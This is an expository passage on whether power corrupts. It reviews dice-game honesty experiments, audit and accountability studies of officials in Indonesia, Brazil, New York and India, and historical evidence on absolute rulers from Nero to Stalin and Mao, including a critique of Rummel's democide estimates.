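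Students who reported higher scores were more likely to want a government job, with a one standard deviation increase in points associated with a 4.2 percentage point increase in the probability of preferring one. The same was true of students who kept more money for themselves when they could have given it to charity. But students who consistently lied to other students in a separate game were no more likely to want one, so the link may not extend to every kind of dishonesty.

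To test whether cheating on the dice game was related to conduct at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Hanna and Iqbal Dhaliwal had already checked the nurses' attendance in surprise visits over about two years for a broader experiment. Nurses who scored above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while still drawing their pay. A nurse's score did not predict whether the doctor at the same health centre turned up, which suggests that the link was not simply due to some centres being badly run. Few other studies have checked cheating for small sums against misconduct at work.

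Hanna and Wang describe the choice of career with a simple model. A person applies for a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

Here k is the government wage, which doesn't depend on ability, and f(A) is the private wage, which rises with ability A. The term g(P, C) is whatever else the person gets from the government job. It increases with P, the satisfaction of serving the public, and with C, the person's willingness to make money corruptly. C adds a lot to g where bribes are common, so the job attracts dishonest people. If bribes are rare, a badly paid government job mainly attracts people who want to serve, because C adds little.

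Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world, fits the second case. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students guessed the outcome of a die roll 40 times, but reported each guess only after seeing the result, and won two kroner whenever the two matched. An honest player is right one time in six, so if a student reports Y correct guesses, an estimate of how often that student cheated is

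cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reports 20 correct guesses, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices out of eight cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others. About one student in six hardly cheated, and roughly one in five cheated almost every time.

The honest students gave more to charity and cared less about pay. These two differences accounted for about 30% of the link between honesty and wanting to work in public administration. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at nine pay gaps. Higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. Governments sometimes raise salaries so that officials won't need bribes, but in Denmark this might attract people more willing to take them.

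These studies measure what students want, not whom the government hires, and some students may want a government job for its security rather than its power. The effect is also modest. In India, students with scores above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job than those below it. If half of the more honest students wanted such a job, about 56% of the less honest ones would, and the less honest would make up 53% of the applicants. In the invented example, that would raise average abuse from 30% to about 31%. For the less honest to make up seven-eighths of the group, the same degree of selection would have to happen more than 16 times in a row.

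Promotions might repeat this process several times, and competition for high office could favour ruthless people much more strongly than the choice of a first job does. The Indian nurses provide slight evidence of this. Nurses who had worked for the government longer had higher dice scores, while those who had stayed longer at the same health centre had lower ones. Hanna and Wang suggest that corrupt nurses may be better at moving to desirable postings, or that centres tend to keep honest nurses. But years of government service might also have made the nurses less honest, which would be corruption rather than selection.

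Other comparisons between countries leave the same uncertainty. Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, gave dice games to 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found more cheating in countries with more corrupt governments. Corrupt governments may attract dishonest applicants, but growing up under one may also make everybody more willing to cheat. *Public Sector Honesty and Corruption*, which used field evidence from 40 countries, found no overall difference in honesty between public and private employees. The gap varied by country, but the results did not support selection as the explanation, and the paper attributes the variation to each country's public-sector culture. Selection among students may therefore be real but too weak to detect once people have spent years adapting to their workplaces.

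If character does matter, employers will want to assess it before they give anyone power. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lamprinakos recommends first finding out what people think about ethical behaviour. Asking them directly may not work. Hanna and Wang's questions about bribery and getting ahead did not predict which nurses would be absent. Their dice game was a better predictor, probably because players didn't feel that anyone was judging their honesty. But if a government used the game to choose its officials, dishonest applicants would soon learn to report an average score.

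## How much does accountability restrain people with power?

Governments that can't reliably pick honest people can still try to deter dishonesty. Several studies have examined how officials behave when their accountability (the chance that someone will reward or punish their conduct) changes but their powers don't. Diplomats in New York left about 98% fewer parking tickets unpaid once the city could take away their number plates. Brazilian mayors who could run for re-election stole about a quarter less than mayors who couldn't. But many diplomats had behaved well even when nobody in New York could punish them, so fear of punishment isn't the only thing that restrains people.

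Laboratory games played for money are less useful for this question. The leaders in Bendahan's games never faced punishment, so those games can't show how much difference accountability would make. Most of the better evidence comes from real officials.

### Raising the chance of an audit

The most direct test of accountability is to audit officials at random without changing their powers. The economist Benjamin Olken did this in Indonesia, according to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017). Before a national infrastructure project began, he randomly assigned villages different probabilities of being audited. About 24% of the reported spending was missing, but a guaranteed audit reduced the missing share by 8 percentage points, or about a third.

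Brazil's federal audit office ran a similar experiment in 2009. It told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

The officials who expected an audit were chosen at random, so the prospect of being checked probably explains why they behaved better. Even so, about 16% of the money went missing in Indonesian villages that knew the auditors were coming. In a 2016 draft of their paper, Avis and colleagues cite Olken's explanation that the audits mostly uncovered mismanagement instead of theft. If the audits seldom led to punishment, officials who stole had little reason to fear them.

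### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, New York police could ticket United Nations diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make the diplomats pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, totalling over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance.

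Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar jobs in the same part of the same city. The table shows some of their figures and each country's score on a corruption index. The index averages zero across countries, and higher scores mean more corruption.

| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Corruption index | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
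|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Russia | 86 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 52 | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 16 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Japan | 47 | −1.16 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A simple economic theory of crime predicts that everyone will park illegally if there is no penalty. Instead, Kuwaiti diplomats averaged almost five unpaid tickets a week each, while the Norwegians had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. By Fisman and Miguel's estimate, moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's, a difference of 3.36 points, reduces the expected number by

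1 − e^(−0.48 × 3.36) ≈ 80%

They concluded that diplomats had brought their countries' norms about corruption with them. But the index is a poor guide to any particular country. Its simple correlation with tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Russia and Colombia were rated much more corrupt than Kuwait, yet their diplomats left few or no tickets unpaid.

In October 2002 the State Department let the city remove the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and the number of unpaid tickets then fell by over 98%. Fisman and Miguel's estimate implies a fall of about 97% when paid tickets are counted too, so little of the fall came from diplomats paying their fines while parking as badly as before. After the change, Kuwaiti, Egyptian and Nigerian diplomats each averaged fewer unpaid tickets than German diplomats had before it. The threat of losing their plates therefore affected diplomats'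 parking more than whether they came from Norway or Nigeria.

Other explanations for the differences between countries fit the data less well. Allowing for national income didn't weaken the link with corruption, though it should have if richer countries had simply rented more parking spaces. The same pattern also appeared in tickets issued between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. more than five blocks from the UN, so the offences weren't all caused by rushing to meetings.

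Punishment at home is harder to rule out. A diplomat from a strict country may have parked legally because he feared his foreign ministry. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their postings did not leave sooner, and a former city official recalled that missions rarely punished anyone. This is reasonable evidence against formal punishment, but a mission can also have its own rule about parking. The 47 Japanese diplomats had practically no unpaid tickets among them, and an instruction from the ambassador is at least as likely an explanation as each diplomat's own conscience.

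The diplomats' restraint also weakened over time, with unpaid tickets becoming more frequent the longer a diplomat stayed in New York. The proportional increase was greatest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. Nearly all of the increase among these diplomats came before enforcement began. Fisman and Miguel suggest that they learned from experience, or from colleagues, that nothing would happen to them. The size of the increase is unclear. Fisman and Miguel report it as 8.4% for each additional month, but their table measures time as the logarithm of months, which would mean only about 6% for each doubling of a diplomat's stay. The difference between countries in how fast tickets increased was no longer statistically significant when they followed the same individuals over time.

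These results suggest that some people follow internalised norms even without any visible threat of punishment, and that where people come from helps predict whether they will. However, parking legally is a fairly small sacrifice, and the same norms may not hold when people could gain far more by breaking them.

### Mayors in their last term

Brazil amended its constitution in 1997 to let mayors serve a second consecutive term, but not a third. First-term and second-term mayors have the same powers, but only first-term mayors can run for re-election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each, inspecting accounts and checking whether the roads, clinics and school meals recorded on paper existed.

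For *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan read audit reports on 476 municipalities and calculated how much of the audited money was linked to fraud. In Itapetinga, officials advertised most contracts for school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only bidder was a firm owned by the mayor's brother. Elsewhere, a rural electrification project benefited a mayor's farm.

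Fraud affected an average of 5.5% of the audited money under 270 first-term mayors and 7.4% under 206 second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan put the reduction at 27%. Their explanation is that a corrupt mayor in his first term will behave well if

r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where r is what he could steal now, μ is what he expects to steal in a second term, E is the value he places on holding office, and δ, which is less than 1, is how much he cares about the future compared with the present. On this account, a mayor can run an honest administration for four years partly because he looks forward to robbing the town later. His restraint would show nothing about whether he cared for its residents.

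But second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors because they have had more time to learn how to steal and to find accomplices, and because voters have chosen them twice. If voters favour capable politicians, and capable politicians are better at stealing, second-term mayors would steal more even without a term limit. If voters instead throw out thieves, second-term mayors should be more honest than average, and the comparison would understate the effect of elections. Ferraz and Finan tested these possibilities by changing which mayors they compared. In the table, a positive gap means that second-term mayors were more corrupt, and the intervals come from the reported standard errors.

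| Second-term mayors compared with | Gap in share of money involving fraud (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, adjusting for differences between mayors and towns | 2.7 | 0.5 to 4.9 |
| First-term mayors who had beaten an incumbent, adjusting for the margin of victory | 3.8 | −0.5 to 8.1 |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| First-term mayors whose characteristics predicted re-election | 3.4 | −0.1 to 6.9 |
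| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator before | 2.7 | −0.6 to 6.0 |

The second row uses only towns where the sitting mayor ran again in 2000. Towns where he barely won had a second-term mayor for the next four years, and towns where he barely lost had a newcomer. These towns should be otherwise similar, so the method accounts for the possibility that corrupt towns re-elect their mayors. It doesn't account for differences between the mayors themselves, which the last four rows address. Half of the intervals include zero, so no single row is decisive, but the gap never shrinks much when the comparison becomes stricter.

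Other results count against experience as the main explanation. Ferraz and Finan separately counted acts of mismanagement that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine or missing attendance records. Second-term mayors committed no more of these than first-term mayors. Mayors who could run again worked harder to win federal grants as the election approached. In the election year, they were about 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to obtain one, despite having less practice.

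The gap was larger in towns without a local judge or local media. Second-term mayors diverted 4.9 percentage points more of the money than first-term mayors in towns with no judge, and 1.2 points more in towns with one. The gap was 9.8 points in towns without a local radio station or newspaper and 1.4 points in towns with one, though only about 80 of the towns had no local media. Where there were local media, second-term mayors diverted less, but first-term mayors diverted more. Ferraz and Finan suggest that a corrupt mayor who expects journalists to expose him before the election has little to gain by diverting less. This is possible, but it means that more scrutiny doesn't always make officials behave better.

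Accountability to voters also had a fairly modest effect. Auditors found at least one corrupt act in 79% of the municipalities, so the prospect of an election didn't stop most mayors. But even under second-term mayors, auditors detected no fraud in more than 92% of the money they examined. Something else was restraining these mayors, whether conscience, the courts or the difficulty of stealing more without getting caught.

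### After the auditors leave

Brazil continued its audit lotteries for years, and by early 2015 auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. The repeat visits let researchers test whether an audit changed later conduct. In the final version of their paper, published in 2018, Avis, Ferraz and Finan report that an audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely.

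The study compared places that auditors were visiting for the second or third time with places drawn for the first time in the same lottery, so chance had determined which places had been audited before. An earlier audit did not noticeably change the risk of a later one, which was about 1.3% in any lottery. The 8% therefore measures the effect of having been audited in a country where every eligible mayor already faced some risk of an audit. Abolishing audits might have had a much larger effect.

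According to Avis and colleagues, mayors probably learned from an audit that the danger was greater than they had thought. Corruption also fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that had been audited, but only in places with a local AM radio station, where a mayor was likely to hear about the neighbour's audit. The audits did not reduce mismanagement. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had become better at hiding theft and found no support for this.

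Avis and colleagues estimated that fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption caused by the audits. A conviction for misconduct bars a mayor from running for any office for at least five years, and annual convictions rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009. Voters also responded to the audits. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2006) compared municipalities audited before an election with others audited after it, and found that the audit policy cut the incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20%, with a larger effect in places with local radio.

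The 72% figure depends on a mathematical model of what mayors and voters want. The 2016 draft used a simpler model and attributed 94% of the fall to legal and other consequences unrelated to elections. The exact share is uncertain, but both versions imply that courts mattered more than voters. That fits the earlier finding that in towns with a judge, second-term mayors, who were not facing re-election, behaved almost as well as first-term mayors.

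Exposing corruption may do little if officials face no consequences. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that senior unelected officials in the audited municipalities stayed in their jobs even when auditors had uncovered strong evidence of corruption. The timing of audits also matters. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Puerto Rican politicians, unlike Brazilian mayors, could anticipate their audits.

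### Getting rich in office

Candidates in Indian elections have to declare their assets each time they stand. As ADR, an Indian organisation that campaigns for electoral reform, points out, researchers can therefore follow the wealth of people who run repeatedly, in and out of power. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), Fisman, Schulz and Vig compared state politicians who won with the runners-up they had beaten. The winners' assets grew 3% to 5% a year faster. At 4% a year, a winner who started with the same wealth as the runner-up would be about 22% richer after a five-year term:

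1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22

The gap also appeared after close elections, so it probably comes from holding office rather than from a talent for making money. Office brings a salary and useful contacts, so faster asset growth doesn't prove theft. But the gap was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers. In an earlier draft, Fisman and colleagues reported that ministers' assets grew 13 to 29 percentage points a year faster than those of losing candidates.

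Ministers have more power than ordinary legislators and more opportunities to enrich themselves, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of power and opportunity. The comparison between states is closer to a test of accountability, though corrupt states may differ from others in whom they elect as well as in how rarely they punish politicians. The figures also cover only declared assets and politicians who stood again, so they miss anyone who made a fortune and retired, and any property hidden in relatives' names.

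Requiring politicians to declare their assets may have driven some of them out of politics. State elections take place in different years, so the disclosure rules reached some states before others. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that incumbents became 13 percentage points more likely to leave politics after disclosure began, while those who stayed became more likely to win. The researchers think voters saw the departures as a good sign. If the politicians who left had the most to hide, accountability improved conduct by changing who held power, even if those who stayed behaved as before. Some honest politicians may also have left because they disliked publishing their finances.

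### Why these officials were not absolute rulers

The people in these studies escaped only some kinds of accountability. The diplomats could ignore a parking fine, but they still worked for governments that could recall them. Brazil's second-term mayors needed a local council to approve their budgets and could be prosecuted for stealing. They could also run again after a term out of office, and 12% of them won the office back in 2008. Indian ministers had to face voters and publish their assets.

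The mayors also couldn't dismiss the people who checked on them. A mayor might bribe or mislead the federal auditors, but he couldn't abolish their office or appoint his brother to run it. An absolute ruler can do both, and can also jail judges and close radio stations. Second-term mayors had lost one restraint but still faced several others, so the gap between them and first-term mayors probably understates how much people's conduct changes when they lose every restraint.

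## How have rulers behaved when nobody could remove them?

Absolute rulers have behaved very differently. The Roman emperor Nero had his mother and first wife killed, while Marcus Aurelius, emperor a century later, asked the Senate to spare men who had joined a rebellion against him. In the twentieth century, governments with few limits on their power carried out the largest mass killings, but other equally unrestrained governments killed far fewer people. There is strong evidence that unchecked power makes terrible conduct possible, but much weaker evidence that it changes a ruler's character.

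### How safe were absolute rulers?

No law provided for removing most of these rulers, but a brother or a general could still kill them. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, about 22% of these monarchs died violently, and murder alone accounted for 15% of all the deaths. That is about ten murders for every 1,000 years of rule, a higher rate than in the most violent places in the world today. At that rate, the chance that someone would murder a king during a 20-year reign was

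1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The most common motive for murdering a monarch was to take the throne. In 969, for example, the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II was murdered by his wife and his chief general, who then became emperor. Neighbouring rulers also murdered monarchs to win territory, and some killers wanted revenge for a rape, a murder or an insult. Only the revenge killings clearly punished bad conduct. A rival who wanted the crown had reason to kill a good king as well as a bad one, so the danger of murder gave kings more reason to fear their relatives than to treat their subjects well. Murders of monarchs became rare after the sixteenth century.

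People also tend to remember the most extreme rulers. A list of notorious tyrants, like Acton's, leaves out the dull kings who had the same powers and did little harm, so it can't show how often power leads to cruelty.

### Nero and Marcus Aurelius

Nero became Roman emperor in 54, aged 16. He depended on the soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, who protected him, and on the armies in the provinces. In his first years he left much of the government to his tutor Seneca and the guard's commander Burrus. Ancient writers thought the two ran it well, but also say that Nero poisoned his stepbrother and possible rival Britannicus within months of taking power. He had his mother killed in 59. In 62 Burrus died, Seneca withdrew from court, and Nero divorced his wife Octavia and had her killed. After discovering a plot in 65, he executed many people and forced others, including Seneca, to kill themselves.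 Three years later several governors rebelled, the guard deserted him and he killed himself.

Nero seems to have behaved worse as his reign went on, but power may not have been the cause. He was also growing up, losing the advisers who had restrained him and making more real enemies. The sources are poor too. Tacitus was a boy when Nero died, and Cassius Dio wrote more than a century later. Tacitus warned that historians had lied about Nero and his predecessors, out of fear while they lived and out of hatred after they died. He was unsure whether Nero had started the great fire of Rome in 64, but Dio was certain that he had.

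Marcus Aurelius came to power in 161, aged 39, after more than 20 years of preparation. He had much the same powers as Nero and immediately chose to share them with his adoptive brother, Lucius Verus. In 175 a general named Avidius Cassius declared himself emperor. Dio reports that after the revolt collapsed, Marcus asked the Senate not to execute any senator for taking part. In his private notebook, the *Meditations*, Marcus warned himself not to turn into a Caesar, so he evidently thought the office could change him.

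Marcus's notebook is better evidence of what he wanted to be than of what he did. He was restrained towards Roman senators, the class that wrote most of the histories, but not towards everyone he could harm. Dio, who admired him, says he wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people who lived beyond the Danube.

### Frederick II of Prussia

We know much more about Frederick II from letters, edicts and diplomats' reports. He inherited the Prussian throne in 1740 and had no parliament that could overrule him. Within days he abolished torture for most crimes. That autumn he published a book attacking Machiavelli's advice to princes, and in December he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia. He later admitted that he had partly wanted to make a name for himself. His rivalry with Austria led to the Seven Years War, in which Prussia lost perhaps a tenth of its people.

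Frederick began his reign as a reformer and started a war of conquest within seven months. Opportunity explains this better than a gradual change of character. His father had left him a large army and a full treasury, and Austria's new ruler, Maria Theresa, looked weak.

Frederick sometimes misused his power for unselfish reasons. In 1779 he jailed several judges because he wrongly believed they had cheated a miller to please a nobleman. He cared about the miller, but nobody could make him check whether he was right.

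### Stalin and Mao

Stalin's colleagues could at first have removed him. Lenin recommended in January 1923 that the Communist Party replace him as general secretary, and its Central Committee had the authority to do so. By the end of the 1920s, Stalin had defeated his rivals. He then forced peasants onto collective farms, which led to a famine that killed at least five million people in 1932 and 1933. Police records opened to historians after 1991 show about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, and Stalin personally approved lists with tens of thousands of names. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1956 that the police had shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected in 1934 to the Central Committee, which had the formal authority to dismiss Stalin.

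Stalin killed far more people after he had secured power, but he had already ordered executions in 1918, during the civil war. By the 1930s he had a much larger police force to carry out such orders. He may also have felt less safe than he was and believed that he could still be removed. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan recalled that when party leaders visited Stalin a week after Germany invaded in 1941, he seemed to expect them to arrest him, though Mikoyan wrote this many years later.

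Mao Zedong led purges that killed thousands of his fellow communists in the early 1930s, long before he ruled China. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that moved peasants into communes and set impossible targets for grain and steel. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a private letter to Mao in 1959. Mao dismissed him and renewed the campaign. Estimates of the deaths in the resulting famine range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

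Other leaders still had some power to restrain Mao. In 1962 he accepted part of the blame for the Great Leap Forward, and other leaders took over much of economic policy. In 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution, during which Liu Shaoqi, the head of state who had helped repair the damage, died in custody. Historians have found many local records from these years, but the party's central archives remain largely closed, so they know more about what happened than about what Mao intended.

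The famine may be explainable without a change in Mao's character. Officials had been reporting false harvest figures to please their superiors, and after Peng's dismissal they had more reason to do so. A ruler who punishes people for bad news can become more destructive simply because he knows less. But Peng had told Mao that the policy was failing, so ignorance can't fully excuse him.

### Rulers who gave up power

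The emperor Diocletian gave up power in 305, after ruling for 20 years, and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. According to a late Roman history, when former colleagues asked him to return, he replied that they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he had planted. Lactantius, a Christian writer who hated him, says that he was ill and that his deputy, Galerius, forced him out. Whether or not he left willingly, Diocletian had not been a mild ruler, since two years earlier he had begun Rome's harshest persecution of Christians.

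Lactantius also describes the dangers of giving up power. A later emperor banished Diocletian's daughter Valeria and ignored her father's pleas to send her home. After Diocletian's death, another emperor had her beheaded. A ruler who expects such treatment has reason to hold on to power even if he no longer enjoys it.

Sulla seized Rome in 82 BC and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. He resigned as dictator within about three years. By then he had killed many of the people who might have taken revenge, and he had thousands of veterans and freed slaves to protect him. He seems to have used terror for particular aims, and he was still able to give up power afterwards.

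### Counting the people governments have killed

In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel rewrote Acton's maxim as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He tried to count the victims of democide, his term for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents, including through forced labour and deliberate famine. From more than 8,100 estimates, he worked out a low and a high total for each of 219 regimes and other groups, then chose a figure in between. His total for 1900 to 1987 was almost 170 million deaths, and he thought the true number could be as high as 360 million. Democracies caused about 1% of the deaths he counted, mainly by bombing enemy cities in wartime.

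Rummel also attributed deaths to individual rulers. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) lists over 42 million for Stalin, nearly 38 million for Mao and nearly 21 million for Hitler. In 2005 Rummel moved Mao to first place because, according to the political scientist Barbara Harff, Rummel had judged that the government caused the famine deaths of the Great Leap Forward intentionally.

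Many of the figures are probably too high. Harff says that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, found that his estimates for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and biased authors, and were much higher than demographic research supports. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. But an underestimate can't fall below zero, while an overestimate has no upper limit. Suppose that a massacre killed 100,000 people, and that one source says 50,000 and another says a million. The midpoint is

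(50,000 + 1,000,000) / 2 = 525,000

or more than five times the true number. Rummel thought the Soviet labour camps had probably killed almost 40 million people over 70 years. Soviet records list fewer than two million deaths in the camps under Stalin. The records are incomplete, partly because camps released some prisoners who were about to die, but such gaps are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

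Estimates for earlier periods are even less certain. *Over 133,147,000 Murdered Pre-Twentieth-Century Democide*, by Rummel and Horowitz, gives a range of 89 million to 260 million for killings by governments before 1900, which is far too wide to justify the exact number in the title.

Rummel's lowest total for authoritarian governments exceeds his highest for democracies, so even large errors wouldn't remove the main contrast. It is less clear that power itself caused the killing. Harff calls power a permissive condition, meaning it allows mass killing without making a government want it. She points out that Saudi Arabia is among the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. In her view, the worst killings, including those under Stalin, Mao and Hitler, came from attempts to remake society according to an ideology. Other research she cites links mass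 killing to sudden changes of government and to civil wars in which a regime faces a serious armed threat.

The disagreement is smaller than Rummel's slogan suggests. In the same chapter, he calls power a necessary cause of democide and says that hatred, ideology or a crisis can lead a government to use that power. Harff's counterexample is Sri Lanka, whose elected government authorised squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels in 1989 and 1990. Unchecked power makes mass killing much easier, but it is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for it. Rummel compared different governments, so his figures can't show whether any ruler became crueller in office.

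### What happens when a ruler dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested how much individual leaders affect economic growth. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after any change of leader would be misleading. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before and after each death.

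Growth rises and falls even when the leader stays the same, so they calculated a statistic, J, that compares the changes around these deaths with ordinary fluctuations. A value of 1 means that leaders make no difference. Jones and Olken found 1.312, so the changes varied about 31% more than usual. The effect on yearly growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is then

σ × √((J − 1) / T) = 6 × √(0.312 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

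Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (6 percentage points) and T is the number of years on each side of the death. For autocrats, J was 1.621, which gives about 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

These results fit the idea that power lets individual differences matter more, which is part of the amplification claim. But equally kind leaders would produce the same pattern if they differed in competence or economic beliefs. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, which suggests his policies were harmful but doesn't show why he chose them.

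Jones and Olken also tested Acton's maxim. If power gradually corrupts leaders, growth should improve most after the death of those who ruled longest. They report that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted the change in growth, even after allowing for how autocratic the country was. This counts against the idea that autocrats govern steadily worse the longer they rule. However, the test used few leaders, and an autocrat can become crueller without slowing the economy. Power might also corrupt leaders within their first few months, in which case time in office would make little difference.

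### Do dictators use their power for good?

Some people admire dictators because they can do good without having to win elections. In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) looked for such leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They compared growth under each autocrat with average growth across countries and years. By chance alone, growth should be significantly above average under about 2.5% of autocrats and significantly below it under another 2.5%. They applied the same method to other outcomes, some of which better reflect how a government treats its people.

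| Outcome | Autocrats studied | Significantly better or higher | Significantly worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 661 | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Protection of property rights | 112 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Government spending on health | 120 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Government spending on education | 182 | 3.8% | 9.3% |

The figures for worse results differed reliably from chance, except the one for health spending (p = 0.07), but none of the figures for better results did. For growth, Rizio and Skali found about 22 unusually good autocrats and about 45 unusually bad ones, while chance would produce about 17 of each.

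Rizio and Skali also checked whether growth changed when these leaders took power. It didn't reliably improve under the good ones, who seem to have inherited economies that were already growing well. It fell under the bad ones, but they had been picked because growth was low during their rule, so some decline from earlier years was likely even if they had no effect. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) likewise found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth.

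Economic growth under an autocrat also doesn't prove that he meant well. Rizio and Skali point out that an autocrat who owns much of the economy may promote growth to enrich himself, or because powerful supporters would otherwise remove him. They could not separate these leaders from benevolent ones, so their count of successful autocrats, though small, probably overstates how many were benevolent.

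Bad results can also come from different motives. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, amassed a fortune of about $5 billion while income per person fell by at least half. His relatives took $71 million from the national bank in 1977 alone. These figures show Mobutu's greed, but Mao caused far more deaths with a policy that wasn't mainly meant to enrich himself.

Research on 179 countries between 1960 and 2010, summarised by the University of Chicago, found slower economic growth mainly in personalist autocracies, where power is concentrated in the ruler. Autocracies with organised parties, legislatures or military limits on the leader grew about as fast as democracies.

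### Kings chosen by birth

Dictators usually have to defeat rivals, which may favour ruthless people. Hereditary kings mostly got power by birth, so their conduct is less likely to reflect that kind of selection. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. It uses grades of each ruler's ability and each state's performance that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913. It also measures changes in each state's territory and urban population.

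A historian may call a king clever because his country did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer needed a measure of ability that didn't depend on the country's success. They used inbreeding, which reduces mental ability on average. Royal families didn't know this, and generations of marriages between relatives made some heirs far more inbred than their parents' relationship would suggest. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that both copies of a person's gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.36%. He began talking at four and walking at eight, and Spain declined during his reign.

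A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by about 14%. Woods tried to exclude moral traits when he graded rulers' ability, so these figures aren't evidence that morally better people made better rulers. Frederick II was a capable ruler, but he started a war partly for fame.

Ability did affect how rulers treated others, though. More capable monarchs improved law and order and their subjects' living conditions, fought fewer foreign wars, and won a larger share of their battles. Some of the harm that chroniclers blamed on wickedness may therefore have come from incompetence.

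Ability mattered much less when parliaments or other institutions limited the monarch. Among monarchs without such limits, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability increased territory by 14% and urban population by 16%. Among constrained monarchs, the estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. These figures are uncertain because inbreeding predicted ability poorly among constrained rulers. In a simpler analysis that used Woods's grades directly, constraints reduced the effect on territory but not on urban population. Still, the results broadly agree with Jones and Olken's finding that modern leaders matter most when they face few constraints.

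### Change of character, opportunity, fear or selection?

To show that power changed a ruler's character, a historian would need to find that he treated people worse over time while his opportunities and the dangers he faced stayed the same. None of these cases meets that standard, because Stalin gained a larger police force, Nero lost his advisers and uncovered a plot, and Frederick inherited an army. Comparing how the same person ruled with and without limits can help. Leopold II, for example, was a constitutional king in Belgium and an absolute ruler in the Congo.

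Selection explains part of the record. Stalin and Mao had both killed before they ruled a country, and each rose through a violent movement in which mercy could be dangerous. But selection can't explain why Frederick, who inherited his throne, invaded Silesia, or why Stalin killed so many more people after he took control than before. Opportunity better explains that increase, because nobody can order hundreds of thousands of executions without a state to carry them out.

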